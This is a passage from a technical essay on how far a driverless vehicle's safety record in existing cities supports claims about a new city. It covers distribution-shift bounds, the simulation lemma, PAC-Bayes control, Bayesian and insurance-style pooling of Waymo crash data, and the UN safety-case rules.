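The growth is linear if one wrong action does limited damage. Let u be the most that a wrong action can add to the total cost of a drive if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Ross and colleagues show that the program's extra cost is then at most uTε, where ε is measured in the situations the program itself gets into. Their training method, DAgger, collects these situations by letting the program act while the expert labels what the program should have done.

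*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows that copying an expert is less fragile than this suggests. If training uses a different loss and the total penalty for a drive has a fixed maximum, the number of demonstrations needed does not have to grow with the drive's length. Penalising a crash only once per drive meets the condition on the penalty. The result also requires that the set of candidate programs include the expert's behaviour and not be too complex. For continuous control, *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) suggests that some dependence on length may be unavoidable, because demonstrations can be used to verify behaviour only close to the expert's own path.

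The driverless record of a finished vehicle already includes the effects of the vehicle's own errors, because the vehicle did the driving. But it includes only the effects those errors had among the source area's road users. If drivers in the target area close gaps sooner when a vehicle hesitates, the same hesitation can have different effects there.

### How small differences accumulate

The overlap of two distributions, Σ min(p, q), is the probability they have in common, and it equals 1 − TV. If a ten-second scenario has 100 steps and the TV between the two areas is at most δ = 0.001 at each step, the overlap at each step is at least 0.999.

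If the steps are independent, the probability of a whole sequence is the product of the probabilities of its steps. The smaller of two such products is at least the product of the smaller factors. Summing over all sequences shows that their overlap is at least (1 − δ)ⁿ, so

TV over n steps ≤ 1 − (1 − δ)ⁿ

For 100 steps this is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 0.095. For 1,000 steps it is 0.63.

In real traffic, each step depends on the one before. In *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, Lobel and Parr (2024) prove the same limit on the difference between the two areas' distributions of situations after n steps, if δ holds from every possible situation. At each step, the distributions keep at least a share 1 − δ of their remaining overlap.

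How close the total comes to the limit depends on the kind of difference. *Total Variation Distance between Product Distributions* (Avital, Kontorovich and colleagues, 2026) shows that over n independent steps with the same TV, the total lies between roughly √n and n times the value for one step, until it approaches 1. Suppose an event happens in 50.0 percent of steps in one area and 50.1 percent in the other. Over 100 steps the TV is only about 0.008, because the difference is small compared with chance variation. If the event never happens in the source area and happens in one step in 1,000 in the target area, the TV is the full 0.095. Rare hazards are more like the second event, so differences in them between areas add up almost in proportion to the number of steps.

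Density ratios compound too. If every step is at most 1.01 times as likely in the target area, a sequence of 100 steps is at most 2.7 times as likely. With a ratio of 1.1 per step, the limit is about 13,800.

A developer who counts complete scenarios in both areas doesn't need these formulas, because the counts already include the accumulated differences. The formulas matter when the evidence covers short steps, such as a check that a traffic simulator accurately predicts the next tenth of a second.

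### The simulation lemma

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that studies programs whose actions affect what they encounter next. One of its basic results, the simulation lemma, limits how much a fixed driving policy's performance can differ between an environment and an imperfect model of it. The same mathematics can be used to limit how much the policy's performance differs between two cities.

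Suppose the policy can fail at any of H steps, and that the same situations and actions count as failures in both cities. The standard lemma limits the difference in the expected number of failed steps to

δ · H(H − 1)/2

The growth is quadratic because the situations at step t can differ by about tδ, and the lemma adds these differences over all steps. (Lobel and Parr write the formula with the L1 distance, which is twice TV.) Their own version uses the overlap argument and gives

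H − (1 − (1 − δ)ᴴ)/δ

With δ = 0.001 and ten steps per second, the two limits are as follows.

| Steps | Driving time | Standard limit on extra failed steps | Lobel and Parr's limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 seconds | 4.95 | 4.79 |
| 1,000 | 100 seconds | 500 | 368 |
| 3,000 | 5 minutes | 4,499 | 2,050 |

For five minutes of driving, the standard limit exceeds the number of steps. Lobel and Parr show with a two-state example that their limit cannot be improved. In driving terms, a car is either moving normally or stranded. It never becomes stranded in the source city, but in the target city it has a 0.001 probability of becoming stranded at each step and then stays stranded, so every later step is a failure.

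A crash normally counts only once, which removes the quadratic growth. The extra probability of a crash in a 100-step scenario is then at most 0.095, but that still allows up to 95,000 extra crashes per million scenarios. Keeping the extra probability below one in a million would require a δ of about 10⁻⁸ in every situation the vehicle could get into, including those too rare to appear in any recording.

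### A whole drive as one example

*PAC-Bayes Control* (Majumdar, Farid and Sonar, 2018) avoids counting steps by treating a robot's entire run through an environment as one example. The input is the environment, the prediction is the path the robot takes through it, and the error is a collision. The effects of the robot's actions all fall within that one example, so only the environments have to be independent. The PAC-Bayes bounds for classifiers then apply, with environments in place of images.

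In the main simulation by Majumdar and colleagues, a wheeled robot had five seconds to drive among 20 to 40 cylinders without hitting one. With only 100 training environments, the method guaranteed a success rate of 82.2 percent in new environments of the same kind, with 99 percent confidence. The actual rate was about 91.3 percent. They also trained a policy in simulation for a small drone. Its guaranteed success rate was 88.6 percent, and it succeeded in 18 of 20 real flights. Twenty flights are too few to check the guarantee closely, since a true success rate of 70 percent would also fit that result.

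They then allowed the new environments to differ from the training environments by a KL divergence of up to 0.0819. The training obstacles tended to be smaller than the test obstacles.

| Training environments | Guaranteed limit on collision rate | Estimated collision rate after the shift |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 27.6% | 8.1% |
| 1,000 | 23.8% | 8.0% |
| 5,000 | 19.7% | 8.2% |
| 10,000 | 18.5% | 8.0% |

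These are useful guarantees for a robot that acts on its surroundings, but two conditions of the experiment don't hold for robotaxis. Majumdar and colleagues knew the size of the shift because they had chosen both distributions of obstacle radius and changed nothing else. Collisions were also common in the experiment. If the failure rate in the training environments were one in a million, the same allowance of 0.0819 would permit a rate of about one in 100 after the shift.

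Herceg and Antunes (2026), in *Distributionally Robust PAC-Bayesian Control*, object that this allowance adds the same penalty for every policy, however well the policy copes with change. Their penalty is the largest Wasserstein distance the developer wants to allow for, multiplied by the controller's sensitivity to disturbances. A controller that reacts less to a gust of wind therefore gets a better guarantee. They work out the sensitivity for linear systems, but city traffic is not linear, and the developer still has to justify the chosen distance. *Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning* (2021) uses the original guarantee to detect that a robot's environments have changed.

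### How many independent examples a record contains

A computer generated each of the robot's environments separately, so they were independent. *Ergodic Control and Controlled Diffusion for Robot Learning* (2026) stresses that a meaningful guarantee of this kind depends on the process that generates the data. On the road, scenarios may not be independent, because a single storm can affect thousands of them.

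Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, point out that automated-vehicle data can cluster by route and weather, and call independence between successive decisions "only approximate, at best". Foster and colleagues note that longer demonstrations need not reduce the error of standard imitation learning, because the moments within each demonstration depend on one another.

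A standard formula shows the size of the effect. Suppose a record has n scenarios in groups of m, and the outcomes of any two scenarios in the same group have correlation c. For estimating an average failure rate, the record is worth about

n / (1 + (m − 1) · c)

independent scenarios. Take a million scenarios and a correlation of 0.01. If the groups are drives of 100 scenarios, the record is worth about 500,000. If they are days of 10,000 scenarios, it is worth about 9,900.

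Counting drives instead of scenarios makes the sample smaller but doesn't by itself require more driving. Three million failure-free scenarios become 30,000 failure-free drives of 100 scenarios each. The tolerable failure rate also changes, from one in a million scenarios to about one in 10,000 drives, and 30,000 failure-free drives are enough to support that rate with 95 percent confidence. The evidence is weaker if the drives share weather or routes. Comparing two areas also becomes harder, because there are far more kinds of drive than of scenario.

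When outcomes depend on one another, a longer failure-free record can be weaker evidence. Salako and Muhammad consider a model in which each outcome may depend on the previous one, and calculate the lowest confidence in the software that is consistent with an assessor's stated beliefs. Failure-free operation raises this confidence at first, but unless the assessor is certain that outcomes are independent, the confidence eventually falls towards zero, because an extremely long run of successes may mean that easy conditions have persisted. This is a worst case over possible beliefs, but it gives a reason to prefer new routes and seasons to more miles on the same road.

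### When the software changes

Developers often change the software between areas, as Waymo does to suit local conditions. Lu and colleagues note that new versions of driving systems are now produced frequently.

The HΔH bound covers every member of H, so it still holds after an update if the new release belongs to H and the developer measures its source error again. The distance and λ don't change. The bound for a fixed system also needs a new source failure rate, and the developer must again justify the term for changes in conditional failure rates, because the new release may behave differently.

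This assumes that the scenarios stay the same, but they depend partly on how the vehicle drives. A software update may therefore make a distance measured between scenarios out of date. A distance between contexts (the road, the traffic and everyone's starting positions) stays current. The HΔH argument remains valid if contexts are the inputs and whole scenarios are the predictions, much as Majumdar and colleagues do with environments.

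Measuring the source failure rate again is expensive, since strictly speaking each release starts with no miles. Replaying old recordings through the new release can save some of the work. As long as the new release acts exactly as the old one did, the recording remains accurate. Once it acts differently, the recording cannot show how other road users would have responded, a limitation that Lu and colleagues also point out. But the developer can count the scenarios in which the two releases diverge, which gives

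new source failure rate ≤ old source failure rate + share of scenarios that diverge

If one scenario in 1,000 diverges, the update adds at most 1,000 failures per million scenarios. If tests of those diverging scenarios show that the new release fails in no more than one in 1,000 of them, the update adds at most one failure per million. This method works best for narrow updates. A retrained neural network may steer slightly differently in almost every scenario, so the developer would have to show which differences are harmless.

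An update that applies a new traffic rule only inside the target city doesn't change the software's behaviour in the source area. The old source failure rate remains correct, but it provides no evidence about the new behaviour. If the rule affects 2 percent of target scenarios, the old and new releases disagree in up to 2 percent of scenarios in the target area and in none in the source area. If both releases belong to H, this update alone can make ½ d_HΔH as high as 0.02.

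Updates can also introduce faults in places where the vehicle already drives. Waymo's school-bus recall concerned software released from 20 August 2025, so miles driven before then could not have revealed the problem. Salako and Muhammad apply their results only to periods between significant updates or changes of environment. They cite other methods that let an assessor use evidence from before a change if the assessor can justify believing the new version is an improvement.

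A software update that lowers the failure rate measured in the source area can raise it in the target area. Suppose an update to the vehicle in the four-scenario example eliminates every failure except those on flooded roads, where the failure rate rises from 1 in 100 to 1.5 in 100. The source failure rate falls from 2.9 to 1.5 per million, while the target rate rises from 103 to 150 per million.

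## Combining evidence from several areas with some from the new one

A developer that operates in several cities can compare a new city with all of them at once. It may also have driving data from the new city, recorded with a supervisor on board or after a limited launch. Both kinds of evidence can lower the upper bound on the failure rate there, but every method of combining them assumes something about how the vehicle's behaviour carries over from one city to another.

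### Each source area separately, or all of them as a mixture

Ben-David and colleagues extend their theory to a learner that trains on labelled data from several source areas. The learner gives area j a weight aⱼ, with all the weights adding up to 1, and picks the member h of H with the lowest weighted error. One of their theorems compares each source area with the target separately:

εₜ(h) ≤ εₜ(hₜ*) + sampling margin + Σ aⱼ · (dⱼ + 2λⱼ)

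Here hₜ* is the member of H with the lowest error in the target area, dⱼ is the HΔH-divergence between area j and the target, and λⱼ is the lowest joint error that any single member of H achieves on the two. The proof converts between source and target error twice, once for h and once for hₜ*, so the bound counts ½dⱼ and λⱼ twice each.

The other theorem pools the source areas into one mixture, using the same weights:

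εₜ(h) ≤ εₜ(hₜ*) + sampling margin + d_mix + 2γ

Here d_mix is the divergence between the mixture and the target, and γ is the smallest sum of target error and weighted source error that any single member of H can reach.

Suppose it rains in 10 percent of scenarios in one source city, 50 percent in another and 30 percent in the target, and the cities differ in nothing else. If H can separate wet scenarios from dry ones, each dⱼ is 0.40. An equal mixture of the two source cities has rain in 30 percent of scenarios, so d_mix is zero. For any mixture, d_mix is at most the weighted average of the separate distances.

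On the other hand, γ is never smaller than the weighted average of the λⱼ, because one program has to do well everywhere. For example, Texas and New York have different rules for drivers who meet a stopped school bus across a divided highway. Suppose such encounters make up 2 percent of scenarios in a source city in each state, and the target city has no divided highways. One program can make no errors in Texas and the target, and another can make none in New York and the target, so both λⱼ are zero. But a program that doesn't take the state as an input breaks one of the two rules, so γ is 0.01 with equal weights, and the mixture bound rises by 0.02.

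Weighting areas differently from their shares of the data also widens the sampling margin. The margin is proportional to √(Σ aⱼ²/bⱼ), where aⱼ is area j's weight and bⱼ is its share of the data. This factor is 1 when the weights match the shares. If one of two cities supplies 90 percent of the data but both get equal weight, the factor is 1.67.

Pooling also helps when assessing a finished vehicle, for which the multiplicative bound is more useful. In the four-scenario example, the largest density ratio was 100, because flooded roads were much rarer in the source area than in the target. Suppose the developer has driven just as much in a second city, where 60 percent of scenarios are plain following, 20 percent left turns, 18 percent night crossings and 2 percent flooded roads. Flooded roads then make up about 1 percent of the pooled record, as they do in the target, and the largest ratio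 falls to 1.36, for night crossings.

The pooled failure rate is 103 per million, which gives a bound of 140 per million. The first city alone gave a bound of 290, and the true rate is 103. Adding the second city halves the bound, even though that city is about 70 times as dangerous per scenario as the first, because the combined record contains many floods. A developer planning to expand should therefore value variety among its existing cities as well as their resemblance to the next one. The calculation still assumes that each type of scenario has the same failure rate in every city.

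### A separate predictor for each area

Mansour and colleagues consider a different case, in which each source area has its own predictor, whose error in that area is at most ε. They want to combine these predictors into one that works in a target area whose input distribution is some mixture of the source areas' distributions.

Combining programs from different areas in fixed proportions can fail badly. Suppose one city's roads are always dry and its program never slows down, while another city's roads are always icy and its program always slows down. Each program makes no errors in its own city. In a city where half the roads are icy, a vehicle that chooses between the two programs at random is wrong half the time, whatever the probability of choosing each.

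Mansour and colleagues instead weight each predictor by how common the input is in that predictor's source area. On an icy road, the vehicle then follows only the program from the icy city and makes no errors. They prove that for any mixture of the source areas, some combination of this kind has an error of at most ε. If the target is not a mixture, the bound grows with the target's Rényi divergence from the nearest mixture. *Algorithms and Theory for Multiple-Source Adaptation* (2018) notes that the early work gave no algorithm for finding the right combination, and provides one.

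The guarantee has no λ because it assumes that a single labelling function is right in every area. It also requires the developer to know, at least approximately, how common each input is in each source area. Averaging can be dangerous in driving, since the average of steering left and steering right around an obstacle is driving straight into it. The proof rules this out by assuming a convex loss, under which the loss of an average is never more than the average of the losses. Choosing one program at random with the same weights would also avoid the problem.

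For a developer with one driving system, the mixture result simplifies to a weighted average. If the target area is a mixture of the source areas and conditional failure rates don't change, the system's failure rate there is a weighted average of its failure rates in the source areas, so it cannot exceed the highest of them.

### Treating areas as a sample

A developer could also ignore the conditions in each city and just count the cities. In July 2026, Quartz listed 11 areas that Waymo already served: Atlanta, Austin, Dallas, Houston, Los Angeles, Miami, Nashville, Orlando, Phoenix, San Antonio and San Francisco. Suppose that all 11 met some safety target, and that areas are independent draws from a population in which a share q would miss it.

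If each draw has probability q of missing the target, the probability that all 11 meet it is (1 − q)¹¹, which falls to 5 percent when q is 0.24. The developer can therefore say with 95 percent confidence only that the next area has at most a 24 percent chance of missing the target. Fourteen successful areas would lower this limit to 19 percent, 59 would lower it to 5 percent, and 299 would lower it to 1 percent.

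Suppose 12 areas will open in random order. If exactly one misses the target, it is equally likely to be in any position. Before any area opens, the chance that the first 11 meet the target and the twelfth misses it is therefore at most 1 in 12, or about 8 percent. Even 8 percent is a high chance of entering a city where the vehicle is not safe enough.

Showing that 11 areas met the target also takes a lot of testing. If the target is one failure per million scenarios, 95 percent confidence that all 11 areas met it requires about 5.4 million failure-free scenarios in each area, or 59 million in total.

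This method replaces λ with the assumption that the next area comes from the same population as the earlier ones, by a process that does not favour easy areas. Waymo's expansion does not fit this assumption:

- **Climate.** Most of the 11 areas have mild winters. Quartz describes Denver as central to Waymo's push into colder climates, and reports that the company first did winter training in the Sierra Nevada, Michigan and New York.
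- **Permission.** A company can open only where regulators let it. In August 2026, according to Campbell's *Waymo receives permission to offer rides in Sacramento and San Diego* (2026), California also let Waymo expand across more of Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area, where it already operated.
- **Shared causes.** Four of the 11 areas are in Texas, two in Florida and two in California. If areas in the same state always succeed or fail together, there are only six independent draws, and the limit rises from 24 to 39 percent.

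If developers enter the easiest cities first, past successes overstate the chance of success in the next city. Software improvements may make them understate it, but then the earlier successes came from a different vehicle. Waymo also promises to validate its system locally before each launch. Eleven successes would therefore be evidence for the whole process of choosing, preparing and testing a city, not for similarity by itself. That process might justify the next launch, as long as the developer doesn't skip the local tests because of past successes.

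Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, make a similar objection to a Bayesian method that others have proposed for nuclear plants. The method treats the failure rates of similar systems as independent draws from one distribution, and Littlewood and colleagues note that the required similarity is often hard to demonstrate, especially for software.

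### Adding labelled data from the target area

Labelled target data reduce the need for any of these assumptions. Ben-David and colleagues analyse a learner that gives weight a to its error on target examples and 1 − a to its error on source examples. With unlimited source data, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the part of the bound that depends on a is

2 · [a · √(d/mₜ) + (1 − a) · A]

Here d is the VC dimension, mₜ is the number of labelled target examples, and A is half the measured divergence, plus its sampling margin, plus λ. The term √(d/mₜ) reflects the noise in a small target sample, and A reflects the bias from using data from a different area.

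The expression in brackets is a weighted average of noise and bias, so the best choice is to put all the weight on whichever is smaller. Source data stop helping once √(d/mₜ) is no larger than A, which happens when

mₜ ≥ d/A²

Ben-David and colleagues illustrate this with d = 1,601 and A = 0.715, which are close to the values in their product-review experiment. The threshold is then about 3,130 target examples. With more target examples than that, using even an infinite amount of source data would only make the bound worse.

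With fewer target examples and limited source data, the best weight is in between. For 1,000 target examples, the formula gives the target data a weight of 72 percent if there are 1,000 source examples and 27 percent if there are 10,000. In the experiments, weights that minimised an approximate version of the bound also gave low actual error, so the theory was useful for training.

λ remains in the bound as part of A, but its coefficient shrinks as the target data get more weight. Nobody has to estimate λ if the learner uses target data alone. To find the threshold, however, a developer needs a value for λ.

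For a finished vehicle, a label records whether the vehicle failed in a target scenario. The noise is roughly √(R/mₜ), where R is the failure rate, and the bias is the largest difference between the source and target failure rates that the developer cannot rule out. With a failure rate of one per million and a TV bound of 0.10 on the difference, source data stop helping after a single target scenario. If the developer could justify a limit of one per million on the difference, source data would keep helping up to about a million target scenarios.

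### When the tests had a different mix from the road

Reliability engineers have developed methods that need no distance between areas. In *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, Bishop and Povyakalo (2016) consider a system that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency. Testers subject it to several classes of emergency, but not in the proportions that occur in operation.

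Suppose the system passes nᵢ tests of class i without a failure, and class i makes up a share pᵢ of real emergencies. The derivation has three steps:

1. If the system fails in a share qᵢ of emergencies of class i, the probability of passing all the tests is at most exp(−Σ nᵢqᵢ).
2. For 95 percent confidence, keep only those failure rates for which this expression is at least 0.05. They satisfy Σ nᵢqᵢ ≤ ln 20, or about 3.
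3. Among these, find the highest overall failure rate, Σ pᵢqᵢ. It is highest when all the failures are in the class with the largest value of pᵢ/nᵢ.

The result is

failure rate ≤ 3 · max(pᵢ/nᵢ)

If the tests have the same mix as operation, the formula gives the usual limit of 3/N for N failure-free tests. Otherwise it gives that limit multiplied by the largest density ratio between operation and tests. The formula is therefore a version of the ratio bound that includes the sampling error in the failure rate.

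In a numerical example from Bishop and Povyakalo, a system has passed 3,000 tests across five classes, with only six tests in the rarest class. They then suppose that the probability of this class is 0.1 higher in operation than in testing, and that the probability of the most common class is 0.1 lower.

| Tests | Operating mix | 95 percent limit on failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original 3,000 | Same as tests | 0.0010 |
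| Original 3,000 | Rarest class rises from 0.2 to 10.2 percent | 0.040 (0.051 by the simple formula) |
| 300 more of the rarest class | Same rise | 0.0022 |
| 300 more of every class | Any class rises by up to 0.1 | 0.0010 |

Extra tests of one neglected class offset most of the harm from neglecting it, and the same is true in the four-scenario driving example. To support a claim of one failure per million in the target area, a developer needs 3 million failure-free scenarios in the target area's proportions. With 3 million source scenarios, it already has enough plain following and left turns, but it lacks about 270,000 night crossings and 29,700 flooded roads. The total shortfall is about 300,000 scenarios, which is 3 million multiplied by the TV of 0.10. Without targeted tests, the ratio bound required 300 million source scenarios.

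TV is more useful here than in the additive bounds because, when the scenario types are known, it is the fraction of extra tests needed to adjust the record to the new mix. The vehicle in the example would fail these tests, since it fails on one flooded road in 100, and the tests are meant to find such failures.

This method replaces λ with the assumption that, within each class, the system fails as often in tests as in operation. A developer who gets the extra flood cases from a simulator or a test track has to show that the vehicle would fail as often on real flooded streets. The classes also have to be narrow enough, because merging night crossings with flooded roads would make the new city look almost covered when it isn't.

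*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) also proposes reweighting existing test results, class by class, to match a modelled operating mix. For test cases drawn at random, it gives a confidence interval whose half-width is proportional to √(p̂/n), where p̂ is the observed failure rate and n is the number of tests. This interval works only for systems that fail often enough to measure. If no test fails, p̂ and the interval's width are both zero, so even one successful test would imply that the system never fails.

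### Conservative Bayesian Inference and the "no worse than" assumption

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues propose using Conservative Bayesian Inference (CBI) to give source evidence partial weight. Few assessors could justify a complete prior for the failure rates in two areas, so CBI requires only a few beliefs from them. It then calculates the lowest confidence given by any prior that fits those beliefs.

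Their example is the city with more adverse scenarios in winter than in summer. The assessor wants to claim that the summer failure rate is at most 1 in 1,000, and starts with three beliefs:

- The winter failure rate is at most 1 in 10,000, with 80 percent confidence.
- The summer failure rate is at most 1 in 10,000, also with 80 percent confidence.
- The summer failure rate is no worse than the winter one, with 90 percent confidence.

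Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues report that 200 failure-free summer scenarios alone give 84.4 percent confidence in the claim, and that adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises this to 89.9 percent. They calculate that the 1,000 winter scenarios can replace about 120 summer scenarios. They also find that the benefit of adding winter scenarios levels off at a value that depends on the assessor's beliefs.

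The paper omits the proof and refers to earlier work, including *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety* by Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021). The formula in that work gives lower confidence for the same beliefs. It corresponds to this prior:

| Probability | Source failure rate | Target failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.1 | 0 | Just above 1 in 1,000 |
| 0.1 | Just above 1 in 1,000 | Just above 1 in 1,000 |
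| 0.1 | 1 | 1 in 10,000 |

This prior fits all three beliefs. After 1,000 source and 200 target scenarios without a failure, it gives the claim a probability of 84.7 percent. The published figure of 89.9 percent is therefore not the lowest possible, unless the example relies on a further assumption the paper doesn't state. The value of the source evidence is similar, since the formula makes 1,000 source scenarios worth about 160 target scenarios.

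According to the same formula, the benefit peaks at about 2,200 failure-free source scenarios and then declines. At the peak, the source scenarios are worth around 260 target scenarios and, on their own, raise confidence from 80 to 83 percent. Beyond about 5,600, they lower confidence below the original 80 percent, and after 10,000 it has fallen to 72 percent. A long perfect record makes it more likely that the vehicle never fails in the source area, and the three beliefs allow a bad target area in exactly that case, as in the second row of the table.

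Salako and colleagues find the same pattern in an example with two cities. A company wants 95 percent confidence that its vehicle causes at most one fatal event per 100 million miles in City B. Without evidence from elsewhere, it needs 75.5 million fatality-free miles there, given 90 percent prior confidence that the rate is a hundred times lower than the limit. If the company is also 95 percent confident that City B is no worse than City A, the formula gives a minimum of about 17 million miles in City B, reached after 460 million fatality-free miles in City A. If it is only 80 percent confident, no amount of driving in City A reduces the requirement for City B.

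The "no worse than" belief replaces λ, and a small doubt about it can account for most of the result. Littlewood and colleagues show this for a system that replaces an older one whose failure rate is known exactly. Suppose the old rate is one per million and the assessor is 90 percent confident that the new system is no worse. With no other information, the expected failure rate of the new system could be as high as about 0.10, because the assessor's remaining 10 percent of probability might all be on the new system always failing.

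This assumption is easier to justify for a change of season, because the roads, traffic laws and local customs stay the same. For a move to another city, a smaller share of adverse weather would not by itself justify 90 percent confidence, because the vehicle might handle local conditions less well. Salako and colleagues suggest basing the confidence on how often similar changes have made things worse. If areas were independent draws, supporting a figure of 90 percent with 95 percent confidence would take 29 consecutive moves to cities that proved no worse.

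### Pooling crash records according to similarity

Insurers have to price coverage in a new city before the insured vehicles have crashed there. They traditionally combine a customer's own record with the average record of all customers, giving the customer's record more weight as it grows. Jang applies this method to Waymo's crashes between June 2025 and April 2026, using mileage estimated from the company's published totals.

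| Metropolitan area | Miles (millions) | Crashes | Crashes per million miles | Weight on own record | Combined estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 36.4 | 254 | 7.0 | 0.39 | 6.1 |
| Phoenix | 46.6 | 134 | 2.9 | 0.46 | 4.4 |
| Los Angeles | 25.7 | 186 | 7.2 | 0.32 | 6.1 |
| Austin | 7.3 | 74 | 10.2 | 0.12 | 6.1 |

The average over all four areas is 5.6. Austin's record has a weight of only 0.12, so the estimate for Austin is close to the average. This traditional method treats every other city as equally relevant. Jang's extension gives more weight to cities that resemble the one being estimated. A neural network turns data on roads, population and human drivers' crashes into features for each city, and a formula called a kernel converts the distance between two cities' features into a similarity between 0 and 1.

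The model then assumes that the parts of two cities' crash rates not explained by measured conditions and software version have a correlation equal to the cities' similarity. This assumption replaces λ. It is more flexible than treating cities as independent draws, but it requires that cities with similar features also have similar unexplained risk for an automated vehicle.

The four cities give little support for the assumption that similar areas have similar crash rates. Austin and Phoenix have a similarity of 0.91, yet Austin's crash rate is 3.5 times Phoenix's. San Francisco and Los Angeles have a similarity of only 0.54 but almost the same crash rate. Differences in measured conditions or software might explain this, and four cities are too few to refute the assumption.

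Jang also tested the models by leaving out one city at a time and predicting its crashes from the other three. The score was a log-likelihood, where values closer to zero are better. The model with a single rate for all cities scored −133, the one with unrelated city effects scored −28, and the one with the learned kernel scored −30. Letting cities differ greatly improved the predictions, but the measure of similarity added no detectable improvement.

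The predictions for new cities are very uncertain. Boston's prediction relies mainly on data from San Francisco, with a similarity of 0.87. Its predicted rate is 1.2 crashes per million miles, with a 95 percent interval from 0.14 to 8.3. Miami's interval runs from 0.045 to 11.3, a factor of 250. Data from local driving would quickly change these estimates. After a million miles in Boston, the predicted rate would fall to 0.55 if there were no crashes and rise to 2.2 if there were three.

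The central predictions for Boston, Miami and Denver are also below 1.2, although no city in the data had a rate below 2.9. They are probably this low because they leave out the effect of the software version that accounts for about 99 percent of the crashes. The model estimates that this version multiplies the crash rate by about six.

Jang lists further limits. The data include every reported crash, regardless of fault, so the rates are about ten times those for liability claims. The model predicts how often crashes happen but not how serious they are.

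Denver can soon provide a direct test, since Waymo opened its service there to the public in September 2026, as Compton reported. The model's 95 percent interval for Denver is 0.2 to 3.9 crashes per million miles. If Waymo's vehicles crash as often there as they did on average in the four original areas, the true rate will be well above that interval.

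## What a safety case can and cannot rest on the bound

To use the bound in a safety case, a developer has to turn it into claims that an assessor can check. The top claim is that the vehicle's failure rate in the target area does not exceed a tolerable limit, such as one failure per million scenarios. Even the limit is hard to choose. *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of how several companies test automated driving, found no generally effective way to decide when a system is safe enough.

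Once the developer has a limit, the multiplicative version of the bound needs three supporting claims:

1. The source failure rate is at most a.
2. No type of scenario is more than w times as common in the target area as in the source area.
3. Conditional failure rates rise by at most c on average, weighted by the target area's mix.

If w · a + c is at most one per million, the top claim follows. The additive version of the bound would limit total variation distance instead, but no two real cities are similar enough for that version to be useful.

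### What the three claims cost

Suppose w is 2 and the developer divides the allowance equally, with half a failure per million for w · a and half for c. The source failure rate must then be at most 0.25 per million. Showing this with 95 percent confidence takes about 12 million failure-free source scenarios. But if the method behind each of the three claims gives a false result 5 percent of the time, the whole argument can fail up to 15 percent of the time. Keeping the total at 5 percent requires about 98.3 percent confidence in each claim, which raises the number of source scenarios needed to 16 million.

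Testing the third claim by driving in the target area would take about 8 million scenarios without a failure to reach 98.3 percent confidence. Testing the top claim directly would take only 3 million for 95 percent confidence, so the developer has to support the third claim mainly by reasoning about laws, customs and the vehicle.

| Claim | Evidence needed | Strongest objection | How the developer can meet it |
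|---|---|---|---|
| Source failure rate | Complete failure records from driving that played no part in choosing the release | The release that enters the new city may not be the one with the record | By measurement, if the software stays the same or the developer tests every change |
| Distance | Counts of scenario types in both areas, recorded with the same kind of driver | The answer depends on the list of types | By measurement for a fixed list of types; not at all for unsorted recordings without further assumptions |
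| Shared right behaviour | A comparison of traffic codes, recordings of local drivers, results from existing cities and some target driving | A custom that nobody has noticed may not show up in the source record or the scenario counts | By assumption, unless the developer drives enough in the target area to make the argument unnecessary |

The objection to the first claim is practical. According to *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, developers currently prepare for a new city by recording human drivers there and retraining the driving policy on the new data. Retraining may well make the vehicle safer in the new city, but the retrained release has no driverless record of its own.

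The second and third claims also have to use the same list of scenario types. Merging night crossings with flooded roads, for example, makes the second claim easier to support but the third harder. A safety case that used broad categories for the second claim and narrow ones for the third would be invalid, although each claim would be true for the categories it used.

An assumption also limits confidence in the conclusion. If an assessor gives the third claim a 10 percent chance of being false, this argument can't provide more than 90 percent confidence in the top claim, however many failure-free miles the vehicle has driven in the source area.

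### What the rules require for a larger ODD

UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, defines a safety case as covering "a given application in a given environment" (quoted in Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023, *Building a Credible Case for Safety*). A developer who enters a new city must therefore show that the old argument still applies there. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues note that UL 4600 encourages the use of operational evidence, and that related principles, such as "substantial equivalence" in US Food and Drug Administration rules, do not specify how much weight to give a prior judgement of "no worse" alongside new evidence.

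In June 2026 a UN forum approved the first global rules for fully automated driving, UN News reported in *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). One part, draft UN Regulation No. 185, is not yet in force. Under a United Nations notice (2026), the countries concerned have six months from 30 July to object, and the regulation takes effect unless more than a fifth of them do. The rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring after launch than on fixed tests with pass marks, according to *ADS* (2026), the UN Economic Commission for Europe's page on the draft guidance.

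Authorities could still test a developer's claims. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that they may require demonstrations, audits or additional tests. The European Commission's *ADS* (2026), a proposed explanation of the testing rules, would let assessors consider the safety case's claims when choosing test scenarios. An assessor could then respond to a similarity claim by testing the vehicle in the scenarios that are more common in the new city.

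One phrase in the draft guidance on the safety case, "no new behaviours or traffic flows", comes close to a similarity condition. WMG's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), a proposal from the University of Warwick department where Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues work, would add traffic density and new types of moving object to it. The proposal would also mention traffic behaviour alongside traffic law, because an ODD does not define traffic behaviour. This is sensible, since two cities can match on every ODD attribute and still have different customs for left turns. But a condition about what is new does not limit how often familiar hazards occur. In the four-scenario example, the target area has no new type of scenario, yet the vehicle fails there 35 times as often.

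Negotiators have considered a proposal that manufacturers of lane-keeping systems summarise their traffic-rule assessment and testing for each territory where the system can be active (GlobalAutoRegs, *TF AVRS Session 13*). These summaries would provide part of the evidence for the third claim.

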